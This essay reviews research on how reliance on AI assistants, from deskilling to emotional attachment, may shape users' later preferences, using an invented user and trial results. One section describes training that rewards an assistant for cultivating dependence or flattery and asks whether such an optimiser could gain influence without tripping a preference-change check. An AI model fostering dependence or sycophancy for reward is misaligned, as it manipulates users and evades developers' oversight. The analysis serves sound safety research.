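# How cultivated reliance on an AI assistant can shape what its users later want

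## What is cultivated reliance, and how could it change what a user wants?

Cultivated reliance is reliance on an AI assistant that arises because training favoured behaviour for its tendency to build reliance. Reliance here means how much a person depends on the assistant for tasks, decisions or emotional support. It usually grows with use, often because the assistant is useful, and it can affect what people later choose. AI safety researchers worry that training could also encourage it. Developers train assistants to score well on some measure, such as users' approval. If people who rely on an assistant more also approve of it more, training may favour behaviour because it builds reliance.

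Ruth, an invented user, runs the office of a small charity. In January she asks an AI assistant a question every week or so, such as what a spreadsheet error means or how to word a notice. By April it drafts most of her letters and she edits them. Over the summer she begins to ask what she should do as well as how to do it, such as whether to renew a lease or how to answer a difficult trustee. At first she checks the answers against a second source, but they are usually right, so she stops. In the autumn she separates from her husband and gets into the habit of talking it over with the assistant in the evenings. When the service goes down for a day in December, she puts off two letters and has a bad night.

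Real users describe much the same things. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected written accounts from 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on AI. They typically used it several times a day, while the rest typically used it several times a week, and they described turning to it for schoolwork, plans, decisions and comfort. One programmer had gone from writing code to reviewing the chatbot's code, and felt their ability to write it fading. Only five of the 74 used a chatbot for companionship, so the feeling of dependence seems to come mostly from ordinary work. The accounts are self-reports from a single point in time, so they cannot show that anyone's abilities actually fell.

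### Four forms of reliance

Ruth's year contains four things that the word "reliance" tends to run together.

Handing a task to an AI assistant is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means doing a mental task with an outside aid instead of in one's head. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, gives the calculator as a harmless example, since an adult who already knows arithmetic loses little or nothing by using one. How much a person has offloaded is not obvious from the finished product. A user might decide every point in a letter and have the assistant type it up, or she might supply only a topic and sign what comes back. The share of machine-written text could be the same in both cases. *Offloading Score* (2026) therefore measures reliance by how the user and the tool divide the mental work, not by how much of the tool's output the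 user keeps.

She may also lose the ability to do some tasks unaided, through lack of practice. This is called deskilling, and it is often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. According to the paper, deskilling matters when people need the lost skill to see their situation accurately, to judge what they care about, or to act on it. Ruth can probably forget spreadsheet formulas without harm, but forgetting how to think through a quarrel with a trustee could matter.

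Attachment is an emotional bond with the assistant, which can show, for example, as distress at losing access. Sharma and colleagues grade it from users who have pleasant routines with the assistant, to those who treat it as a substitute for other relationships, to those who say they do not know who they are without it. Ruth is somewhere in the middle. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional reliance as how far someone turns to an AI for support and for managing feelings. It reserves *overreliance* for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and does not treat attachment in itself as a problem.

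Finally, Ruth complies by habit. Compliance here means the share of her choices in which she follows the assistant's advice where she would otherwise have chosen for herself. An older term for how this goes wrong is automation bias, which *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes as a tendency to give automated recommendations too much weight, check them less and so adopt their errors.

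A person can have one of these without the others. A translator may offload nearly all her first drafts and still check every line, and a lonely man may adore his chatbot and ignore its advice. But they also reinforce one another. Somebody who has lost a skill will struggle to check work that depends on it, and may comply for lack of a practical alternative.

### Three routes to a different choice

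Suppose in December a friend offers Ruth a more interesting job at an organisation that forbids AI assistants. Back in January she would have accepted, but now she turns it down. Reliance could have caused this change in any of three ways.

Her abilities and alternatives may have changed while her tastes stayed the same. She still wants to do interesting work and do it well, but she now writes slowly without help, and the colleague who used to read her drafts has got out of the habit. Refusing is quite sensible in her situation.

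She may have come to follow the assistant's advice with less checking. When she asked about the offer, it advised caution, and she went along without weighing the matter as she would have in January. She still cares about the same things, but they played little part in the decision.

Or her tastes may have changed. She may now dislike starting a piece of writing alone, or no longer care whether she writes well. In either case, she would refuse the job even if she had her old skills back and nobody was advising her.

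One way to tell these apart is to ask what would reverse the refusal. If a month of practice would change her mind, the cause was her abilities. If an evening of thinking it over by herself would do it, the cause was compliance. If neither would, her tastes have probably changed. Sharma and colleagues give an example that allows a similar distinction, in which a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person may still value the forest but, short of time, let an AI draft a public comment and fail to check it, so that it misstates their position. Or subtle pressure in conversation may change the person's value judgement itself, so that they accept that economic needs override the forest's protection.

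How many of the three routes count as preference change depends on how "preference" is defined. Economists often infer preferences from choices, and by that standard Ruth's preferences changed whichever route she took. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking. This definition excludes a mere loss of skill. Whether it excludes compliance is less clear, because the paper includes habits among the automatic processes it considers, and a settled habit of deferring might qualify.

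A person's preferences also don't all change together. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Ruth could keep her belief in good writing all year while her desire to use the assistant in the evenings grew stronger. She might even come to want it more than she enjoys it, since wanting to repeat an experience is different from liking it.

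The three routes can also combine over time, because lost skill or unchecked advice may later change a person's tastes. In Franklin and colleagues' framework, a person's capabilities, surroundings and behaviour each affect preference, and one regularity they cite is that people on average prefer activities they find easy. If Ruth's skill at a task fades in spring, she could dislike the task by winter. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A person who follows advice on matters she has no strong feelings about may therefore come to prefer what was advised. We can't tell from this work how fast such changes happen with AI assistants, or how large they are.

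### Dependence and power

Ruth's reliance would matter less if it gave nobody any hold over her. The reason to think that it does comes from sociology. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties and is not something that one of them simply has. He defined dependence first. A's dependence on B rises with how much A has invested in goals that B helps to bring about, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. B's power over A is the amount of resistance from A that B could potentially overcome. His central proposition is that the two are equal:

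power of B over A = dependence of A on B

If a home builder badly wants a loan and knows of only one lender, that lender has power over the builder. If a second lender opens in town, the first has less power, even though it has done nothing differently.

Ruth became more dependent during the year by both parts of the definition. She has more invested in what the assistant provides, and she has fewer other ways of getting it because she can no longer rely as much on her own skill. The assistant's memory adds to her dependence. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies Emerson's idea to systems that log their conversations with a user, who cannot reconstruct that history without them. A rival assistant or a new friend would start without knowing what Ruth has told this assistant over the year.

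Power in Emerson's sense is a potential, so it exists even when nobody is using it and neither party has noticed it. He imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves in and befriends one of them. The child with the new friend gradually comes to dominate the other, and neither necessarily understands why. Power can also extend beyond the matter in which the dependence arose. A person who depends on someone for love and respect, for example, may follow them into crime. Similarly, the comfort Ruth gets from the assistant in the evenings could make her more inclined to follow its advice about the lease. Emerson also describes "cost reduction", in which dependence comes first and the weaker party's values then shift so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less.

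Emerson's account fits AI imperfectly. He wrote about persons and groups who make demands on each other, and he held that power becomes visible only when a demand goes against the other side's wishes. An assistant mostly makes suggestions, and the company behind it may never exploit its advantage. Dorri and Zwick reply, reasonably, I think, that the imbalance exists even when the system is benevolent, but until someone uses the imbalance, it is only a risk of harm. The company also depends on its customers, although it can lose one customer far more easily than Ruth can replace her assistant. Ruth has remedies too, since Emerson's ways to restore balance include caring less about what the other party supplies and finding it somewhere else.

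### When a system gains from being relied on

The assistant described so far could be an entirely passive tool. The account changes if something in its design selects for reliance. Explaining this requires a few terms from machine learning.

An optimiser is a system that selects its actions, by training or by planning, to maximise a reward, which is a number that scores how well the system has done. A chess program's reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers of assistants have commonly collected people's judgements of the system's answers, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used its predictions as the reward. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent.

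A reward can cover one answer or a long run of them. When it covers a long run, the optimiser multiplies the value of a later reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and at 0.99 for about 90%. A system with a factor near 1 will give up something now for a gain much later.

A user model is the system's or its designers' representation of how users behave and how they change in response to the system. A simple model might include only fixed tastes for Ruth, while a richer one might let her tastes drift or her trust grow with each good answer. An assessment based on a user model will miss whatever the model leaves out.

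Suppose Ruth asks an assistant about a spreadsheet error that comes back every month. It could explain the cause, and she would never need to ask again, or it could repair this month's file, and she would return in four weeks. If the reward covers a single exchange and she likes both answers equally, training favours neither. If the reward counts her approval or her visits over a year, the repair may score higher because it keeps her coming back. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a similar trade-off mathematically. In the model, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than the best answer and loses some approval at first, but a user who already defers to the system second-guesses it less and rates its later answers higher. Oberman assumes, rather than measures, that reliant users give higher ratings.

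Cultivated reliance is reliance that an AI system's behaviour increases *because* more reliance raises the system's reward. If that extra reward disappeared, training would no longer favour the behaviour. Reliance can also be a by-product of good help, which would continue even if reliance earned no reward. The two can look identical in a transcript, since a warm and competent reply may occur in either case.

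A system can cultivate reliance without consciously planning to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines intention purely in terms of incentives. Under its definition, a system intentionally influences something if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. A system has a control incentive when influencing a variable would raise its reward. Training that repeatedly favours whatever scored well is enough to produce this kind of intention, even if the system neither understands dependence nor wants it.

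This strict definition leaves out some cases that people might expect it to cover. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and also examined feedback that users had submitted. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. A system that learns from such ratings might well become more flattering, and users might rely on it more. But if the system learns to flatter because flattery earns a better immediate rating, the added reliance is a side effect and has not been cultivated. It can still do damage. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that systems built for immediate helpfulness may undermine the long-term abilities of the people they help, and this argument does not depend on any incentive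 to do so.

A developer worried about manipulation might monitor users' preferences. Kanwal and Tran want AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, to include measuring and governing how these systems influence the formation of preferences. The developer could compare Ruth's preferences with a baseline, the course they would have followed under some reference behaviour, such as that of an assistant that only answers factual questions. If her preferences stay close to that baseline, they pass the check. The developer might go further and treat her preferences as "delicate state", a part of the world that the system may not use as a means to reward, though it may use everything else.

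Yet Ruth's tastes could match the baseline all year while she lost her skills, her alternatives and her habit of checking. In Oberman's everyday example, a driver asks for directions, finds them usually right and stops checking them. A year later the driver cannot reconstruct the route alone, though the driver's goals never changed. Oberman also points out that a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes behaviour would not detect the growing reliance. His model leaves out changes in wants, so his argument about behaviour checks does not settle what a check on preferences would catch. Such a check might work if lost skill and habitual deference soon show up as altered tastes. Reliance might also confer little influence, or lose a system more reward than it gains. The question is therefore whether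 an optimiser can gain influence through reliance without triggering a check on preference change.

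## Does emotional attachment to an AI change whom people turn to?

In the autumn Ruth began regularly talking to the assistant about her separation in the evenings. On some of those evenings she might once have rung a friend. If so, her attachment has changed whom she turns to, and she is more dependent in Emerson's sense because she has fewer other sources of comfort. Several teams have run trials to test whether a few weeks, or even a few minutes, of conversation with an AI can cause such a shift. Most of the trials asked participants what they would do next time, and few tracked their later behaviour.

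Ruth might go back to the assistant because she enjoys the conversations. She might also feel a pull to return that no longer depends much on that enjoyment. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience *liking* and the drive to seek it again *wanting*. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist as liking fades, as when a gambler keeps returning to a game that gives less and less pleasure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a chatbot for a month.

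### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, needed to make one chatbot friendlier than another while changing as little else as possible. They did it with a steering vector. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

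steered activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on thousands of paired replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it, and applied it to an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B. At λ = +1 the chatbot jokes, talks about its feelings and claims to have had personal experiences. At λ = −1 it is formal and distant, and at 0 the model is unchanged. They used a vector instead of written instructions, which are simpler, because users can talk a model out of instructions. In simulated chats, a request to change style changed the steered model's friendliness by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given written instructions.

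The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% to 88.6% over a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with a warm chatbot may therefore have been responding partly to being agreed with.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five settings of λ, to discuss either their own emotional lives or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The main comparison was between the two warm settings and the two cold ones. Because every participant talked to an AI, the trial can show the effect of warmth but not the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

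After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the warm chatbots and slowly rose for the cold ones. People rated the two almost equally helpful at every stage.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week participants rated the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the paper's measure of separation distress. The warm groups' ratings averaged about 6 points higher. Distress rose in all groups, by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer chatbots. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Over the same month people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also steeper with the warmer ones.

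At the end, participants said how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. After adjusting for their answers at the start, the warm groups scored 5.83 points higher than the cold groups on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 3.20 to 8.46. Talking about emotional matters instead of policy made a difference of 7.50 points. These are gaps between groups, so warm chatbots may have raised people's interest, cold ones may have lowered it, or both. People also still found the warm chatbots a little more engaging than the cold ones at the end, which might be reason enough to want more of them, so the 5.83-point gap doesn't show by itself that wanting had become separate from liking.

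Individual participants' ratings give better evidence that liking and wanting can change differently. Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend line to each person's liking for the chatbot and another to their wanting, using separation distress as a proxy for wanting. Both lines rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming.

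That 23.0% covers everyone in the trial, including people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot. The effect of warmth is much smaller. The paper reports a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. Emotional conversation had about the same effect as warmth. For the two combined, which is closest to how people use a companion app, the number needed to harm fell to 11, or about nine extra cases in every hundred people.

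Even these figures probably include some mild cases, because the main classification depends on whether each line slopes up or down, however gently. Someone who found the chats a little stale by the fourth week and was a little sorry that the study was ending would count.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, below the warmest setting, which put some people off. To measure how warm commercial products were, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model grade how relationship-seeking each reply was on a scale from 1 to 10. The grades rose by 0.95 points per year of release. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, so models were moving towards the level at which people in the trial became most attached. Models released since then may differ.

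The paper offers a plausible reason for the trend. Developers usually collect users' ratings after single conversations, and a warm chatbot's advantage is largest when people first use it. Like the reliance that follows from flattery, attachment that grew out of training on these ratings would be a side effect rather than something developers cultivated.

After a month, people with warm chatbots were no better or worse off in emotional health, loneliness or social connection than people with cold ones. They felt slightly better straight after each chat, but this benefit faded too. Whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations mostly had no effect, although Dorri and Zwick see such memory as a source of power over users. Four weeks of short chats may create too little shared history for users to mind losing it.

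A behavioural test produced mixed results. Participants could finish the study immediately or stay on, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. The warm and cold groups did not differ reliably, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

The team ran a second study to test whether repeated contact mattered. In it, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot in one session and answered questions again about five weeks later. Warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in future companionship. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. These differences between the studies fit the idea that attachment builds with exposure, but the comparison is not randomised, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots only within each study.

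### Which partner people choose next time

The trial of warm and cold chatbots measured appetite for AI companionship, but not whether people would choose an AI over a person. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured that preference in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their preference, told them which it was, and had them exchange text messages for five minutes. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both the AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive.

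Afterwards, participants chose whom they would talk to the next time something significant happened to them. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference held whether people had first asked for an AI or a human, so it does not simply reflect what they already preferred.

Most of the gap between the two groups' later preferences seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and found it better than they had feared, rather than from people won over by five minutes with an AI. Most participants wanted an AI from the outset, probably because the human on offer was a stranger. By the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the people who ended up with an AI had asked for one, as had about 62% of those who ended up with a human. After the conversations, the first group had moved only 2 or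 3 percentage points towards AI, while the second had moved about 17 points towards humans. These shifts are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". Among people who talked to a stranger, ratings of how non-judgmental the stranger was rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale.

The assignment was also not perfectly random. Anyone who waited more than three minutes for a human partner went to the AI instead, and more people dropped out of the human conversations because of technical trouble or short exchanges. Neither problem looks large enough to produce a gap of almost 25 points.

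A choice made moments after a conversation might not last. The longest study in the same paper was a 28-day trial, done in collaboration with OpenAI, that asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. One group got personal topics, another non-personal ones, and the third could talk about whatever they liked. On the first and last days, all participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could mark both an AI and a human.

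| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, day 1 to day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 to day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports these results, in slightly different terms. It gives the personal group's shifts as 11.6% towards AI and 10.3% away from humans, both in percentage points. In relative terms, the share choosing an AI grew by more than a third and the share choosing a human fell by about an eighth. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports other outcomes of the trial. All three papers use data from the same 981 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

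The trial had no group without AI, so the overall drift towards AI could partly reflect whatever else was happening that month. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence because people in the non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day and their preferences barely changed, which makes them a baseline for the other two groups. The groups started from different levels, but a chance difference would tend to shrink with time, and this one grew. After adjusting for starting preferences, Shi and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing an AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Only the personal group's fall in choosing a human differed reliably from the change in the non-personal group.

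Dropout is a more serious worry. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because the researchers excluded those who missed surveys or daily tasks. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out, especially in the personal group, and their absence would make the shift look larger than it was.

The open-ended group is perhaps the most relevant to someone like Ruth, who first came to the assistant with spreadsheets. An automated classifier labeled only about 10% of that group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much. Shi and colleagues argue that people often receive emotional support unexpectedly while doing something else. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, and gets a sympathetic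 answer. After that good experience, the worker is more willing to look for another. They call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. They also suggest that turning back to friends may become harder as people put less into their friendships, but the trial didn't measure this.

### Does the chatbot take the place of people?

A person can become more willing to confide in an AI and still see just as much of her friends. The trials have mostly found small effects or none on how much people see their friends.

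Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle as a comparison, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

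The Replika users did report a stronger desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 among the players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a desire to connect with other people, which would be the opposite of displacement. But the questions about wanting someone to talk to, support or company didn't specify from whom, so a person who wanted another chat with Replika could have given the same answers.

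Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people from each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) were still playing or had kept playing for a while, compared with 14 (22%) who had kept using Replika. This is the closest result here to a record of what people did once they were free to stop, and it counts against the idea that a companion chatbot is unusually habit-forming for the average person. It is weaker evidence about a susceptible minority, because six of the 65 Replika users were still using it when asked, and a group this size could not reliably reveal an effect on one person in 23. Word games may also be a demanding comparison, since many people take them up as a daily habit.

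The small groups also limit what the null results on relationships can show. Fang and colleagues' trial with OpenAI was six times as large and did find slight changes. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants reported being a little less lonely over the month and socialising a little less with other people. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. But people chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness could just as easily have led to longer use as resulted from it.

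Other trials have had differing results. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to general-purpose chatbots about their lives. Participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and said they enjoyed time with other people more as the weeks passed. In an older study by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. Over time, they found it less appealing as company and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was far simpler than today's assistants, so this result is weak evidence about how people respond to current ones.

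People who chose to use a companion app often differ from people whom researchers assigned to one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. The review also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, about a third of whom had at some time taken a serious matter to an AI companion instead of a person. These teenagers reported actual behaviour, not just intentions, but the finding does not show how often this happened or whether they also spoke to a person later.

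A chatbot may not always be the worse choice. According to De Freitas, talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching videos or keeping a journal. The relief recurs through a week of daily use but does not build up. In another trial, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. If someone would otherwise spend the evening watching videos, turning to the assistant takes little away from anyone. That may not hold if they could have reached a friend by phone instead, and the trials rarely make that comparison.

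### Learning that it helps, or wanting it anyway

Suppose Ruth now takes her troubles to the assistant first. She may have learned that it is good at helping with them, so her beliefs have changed but her tastes may not have. Or she may have come to want its company for reasons that have little to do with how much it helps.

The five-minute experiments support the learning explanation. After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had asked for a human ended up rating the AI's support as highly as people who had asked for an AI had expected to. People who asked for a human and got one received less support than they expected. Shi and colleagues also found that people rated the AI above a human for empathy and enjoyment only if they had asked for it, though an automated check found its replies equally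 empathetic either way. So people who had wanted a human thought better of the AI's support afterwards even though they did not especially enjoy talking to it.

Learning would also account for the pattern across topics in the 28-day trial. Someone who discusses only non-personal topics learns little about how well ChatGPT consoles people, so she has no reason to change her mind. But the same pattern would appear if personal conversation created attachment. Shi and colleagues report that participants were more likely to prefer AI afterwards if they shared more problems, sought more support, or had a chatbot that more often validated their feelings or expressed affection. Since people who seek support get more of it, we can't tell from these correlations whether the support or the preference came first.

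The results of the month with warm and cold chatbots are harder to explain by learning alone. Users rated the warm chatbots no more helpful than the cold ones, gained no more wellbeing from them, and felt less understood by them over time. People who were only tracking the benefits might have lost interest, yet the warm groups ended up more interested in AI companionship than the cold groups. Kirk and colleagues also found that sadness at parting strongly predicted an intention to seek more companionship, though general fondness could produce both. Learning might explain the warm groups' greater interest if pleasure counts as a benefit, because the warm chatbots still gave slightly more of it.

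De Freitas suggests another motive besides learning and craving, which is that people look after those who seem to need them. Some apps make their companions appear hurt when a user leaves, and the user could stay out of a sense of responsibility. On this view, people may see less of their friends because they are caring for the AI instead, even if it gives them little comfort in return. This is still a hypothesis, and the review proposes tests for it but reports no results. It would apply less to an assistant like Ruth's, which doesn't act as if it needs her.

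Emotional attachment to an AI may not be tied to one product. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk once a week to a generic chatbot. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. If comfort transfers this easily, users can switch assistants, and the company behind the first is less able to keep them. But switching wouldn't lead them back to their friends, because they would have become more willing to turn to AI in general.

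One way to separate learning from wanting is to try to reverse the change, since a belief should give way to new evidence. The five-minute experiments included something like this test. Many people who had asked for an AI wanted a human next time after one decent conversation with a stranger, so their preference for AI was evidently not very firm. But they had not just spent a month confiding in a chatbot, and the month-long trials did not include a good human conversation after the chats to see whether preferences moved back.

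The answer would matter to a developer who checks whether an assistant is altering its users' preferences. If Ruth has learned that the assistant consoles her well, her preferences match the baseline and the check finds no change, though that doesn't settle whether such learning is harmless. If she has come to want its company whether or not it consoles her, the check should find a change. A record of whom she turns to in the evening would look the same in both cases.

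## Does handing over tasks make people need the assistant more?

When the service went down for a day in December, Ruth put off two letters. She may have preferred to wait, but if a year of handing over her letters had made her worse at writing them, she also needed the assistant more than she had in January, even if she felt no differently about it. For that to happen, handing over tasks must reduce what people can do alone, and people who can do less alone must then hand over more. Several trials have tested whether handing over tasks reduces ability. Whether reduced ability leads people to hand over more has been tested much less, and the case for it rests largely on mathematical models.

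### Taking the assistant away

The simplest test is to let people work with an AI for a while, remove it, and compare them with people who never had it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,000 high-school students, in a trial summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Some students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4, and others practised without it. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and finds less learning there, though nobody assigned those students to use AI or avoid it.

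Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, had to learn a Python library that none of them knew. They completed two coding tasks, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, as InfoQ (2026) reported, and the widest gap was on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily have been chance. The debugging result matters most for reliance, because a programmer who can't find errors in code can't check the assistant's work.

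*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports a reading comprehension experiment with 168 participants. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had been using it solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more of those problems. The researchers interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence and motivation. If so, the AI may have changed what people were willing to attempt as well as what they could do. But they had just lost a tool they were getting used to, so the effect might wear off.

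The students and programmers were learning something new, and they failed to gain a skill they might otherwise have gained. Ruth could already write a good letter in January, so evidence about experienced workers is closer to her case. That evidence is more mixed.

### Two studies of endoscopists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). They worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the fall, 1.6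 to 10.5 percentage points). The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal pattern could explain some of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the AI, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no reliable change in either group between the first phase and the last.

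Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once people go back to working without AI.

The Norwegian figures suggest another explanation. The AI made no detectable difference to the experienced doctors even while they had it, when their rate was 26.7%. If they barely relied on it, it had little chance to erode their skills. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were also still learning. On average 17 months separated their first phase from their last, and ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. So the trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors, but weaker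 evidence about less experienced ones.

### How people use the assistant

Whether people lose skill also seems to depend on how they use the AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reports that in Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked conceptual questions or adapted the AI's suggestions by hand still learned, while those who delegated passively did not. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports some gain in productivity among participants who handed over all their coding, so passive delegation still had some appeal. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been keener learners to begin with.

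*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. Users improved more slowly if their practice records showed more of a pattern that the paper links to AI use. The exception was users who had made the rosters of two elite programming competitions. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for these competitions requires real skill, so they admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. This is an association, but it fits the trial results. People seem to improve less when AI does the thinking they would have learned from.

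### Does lower skill lead to more use?

None of this yet shows that people with weaker skills go on to use the assistant more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked for it did worse in the final stage. A person who finds the puzzles hard might both ask for more help and learn less, so the AI may not have caused all of the difference. Because nobody could ask for help in the final stage, the experiment could not show whether the people who did badly would have asked for more.

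*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites work by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood that it would weaken their skills in the long term.

### A model in which skill and reliance affect each other

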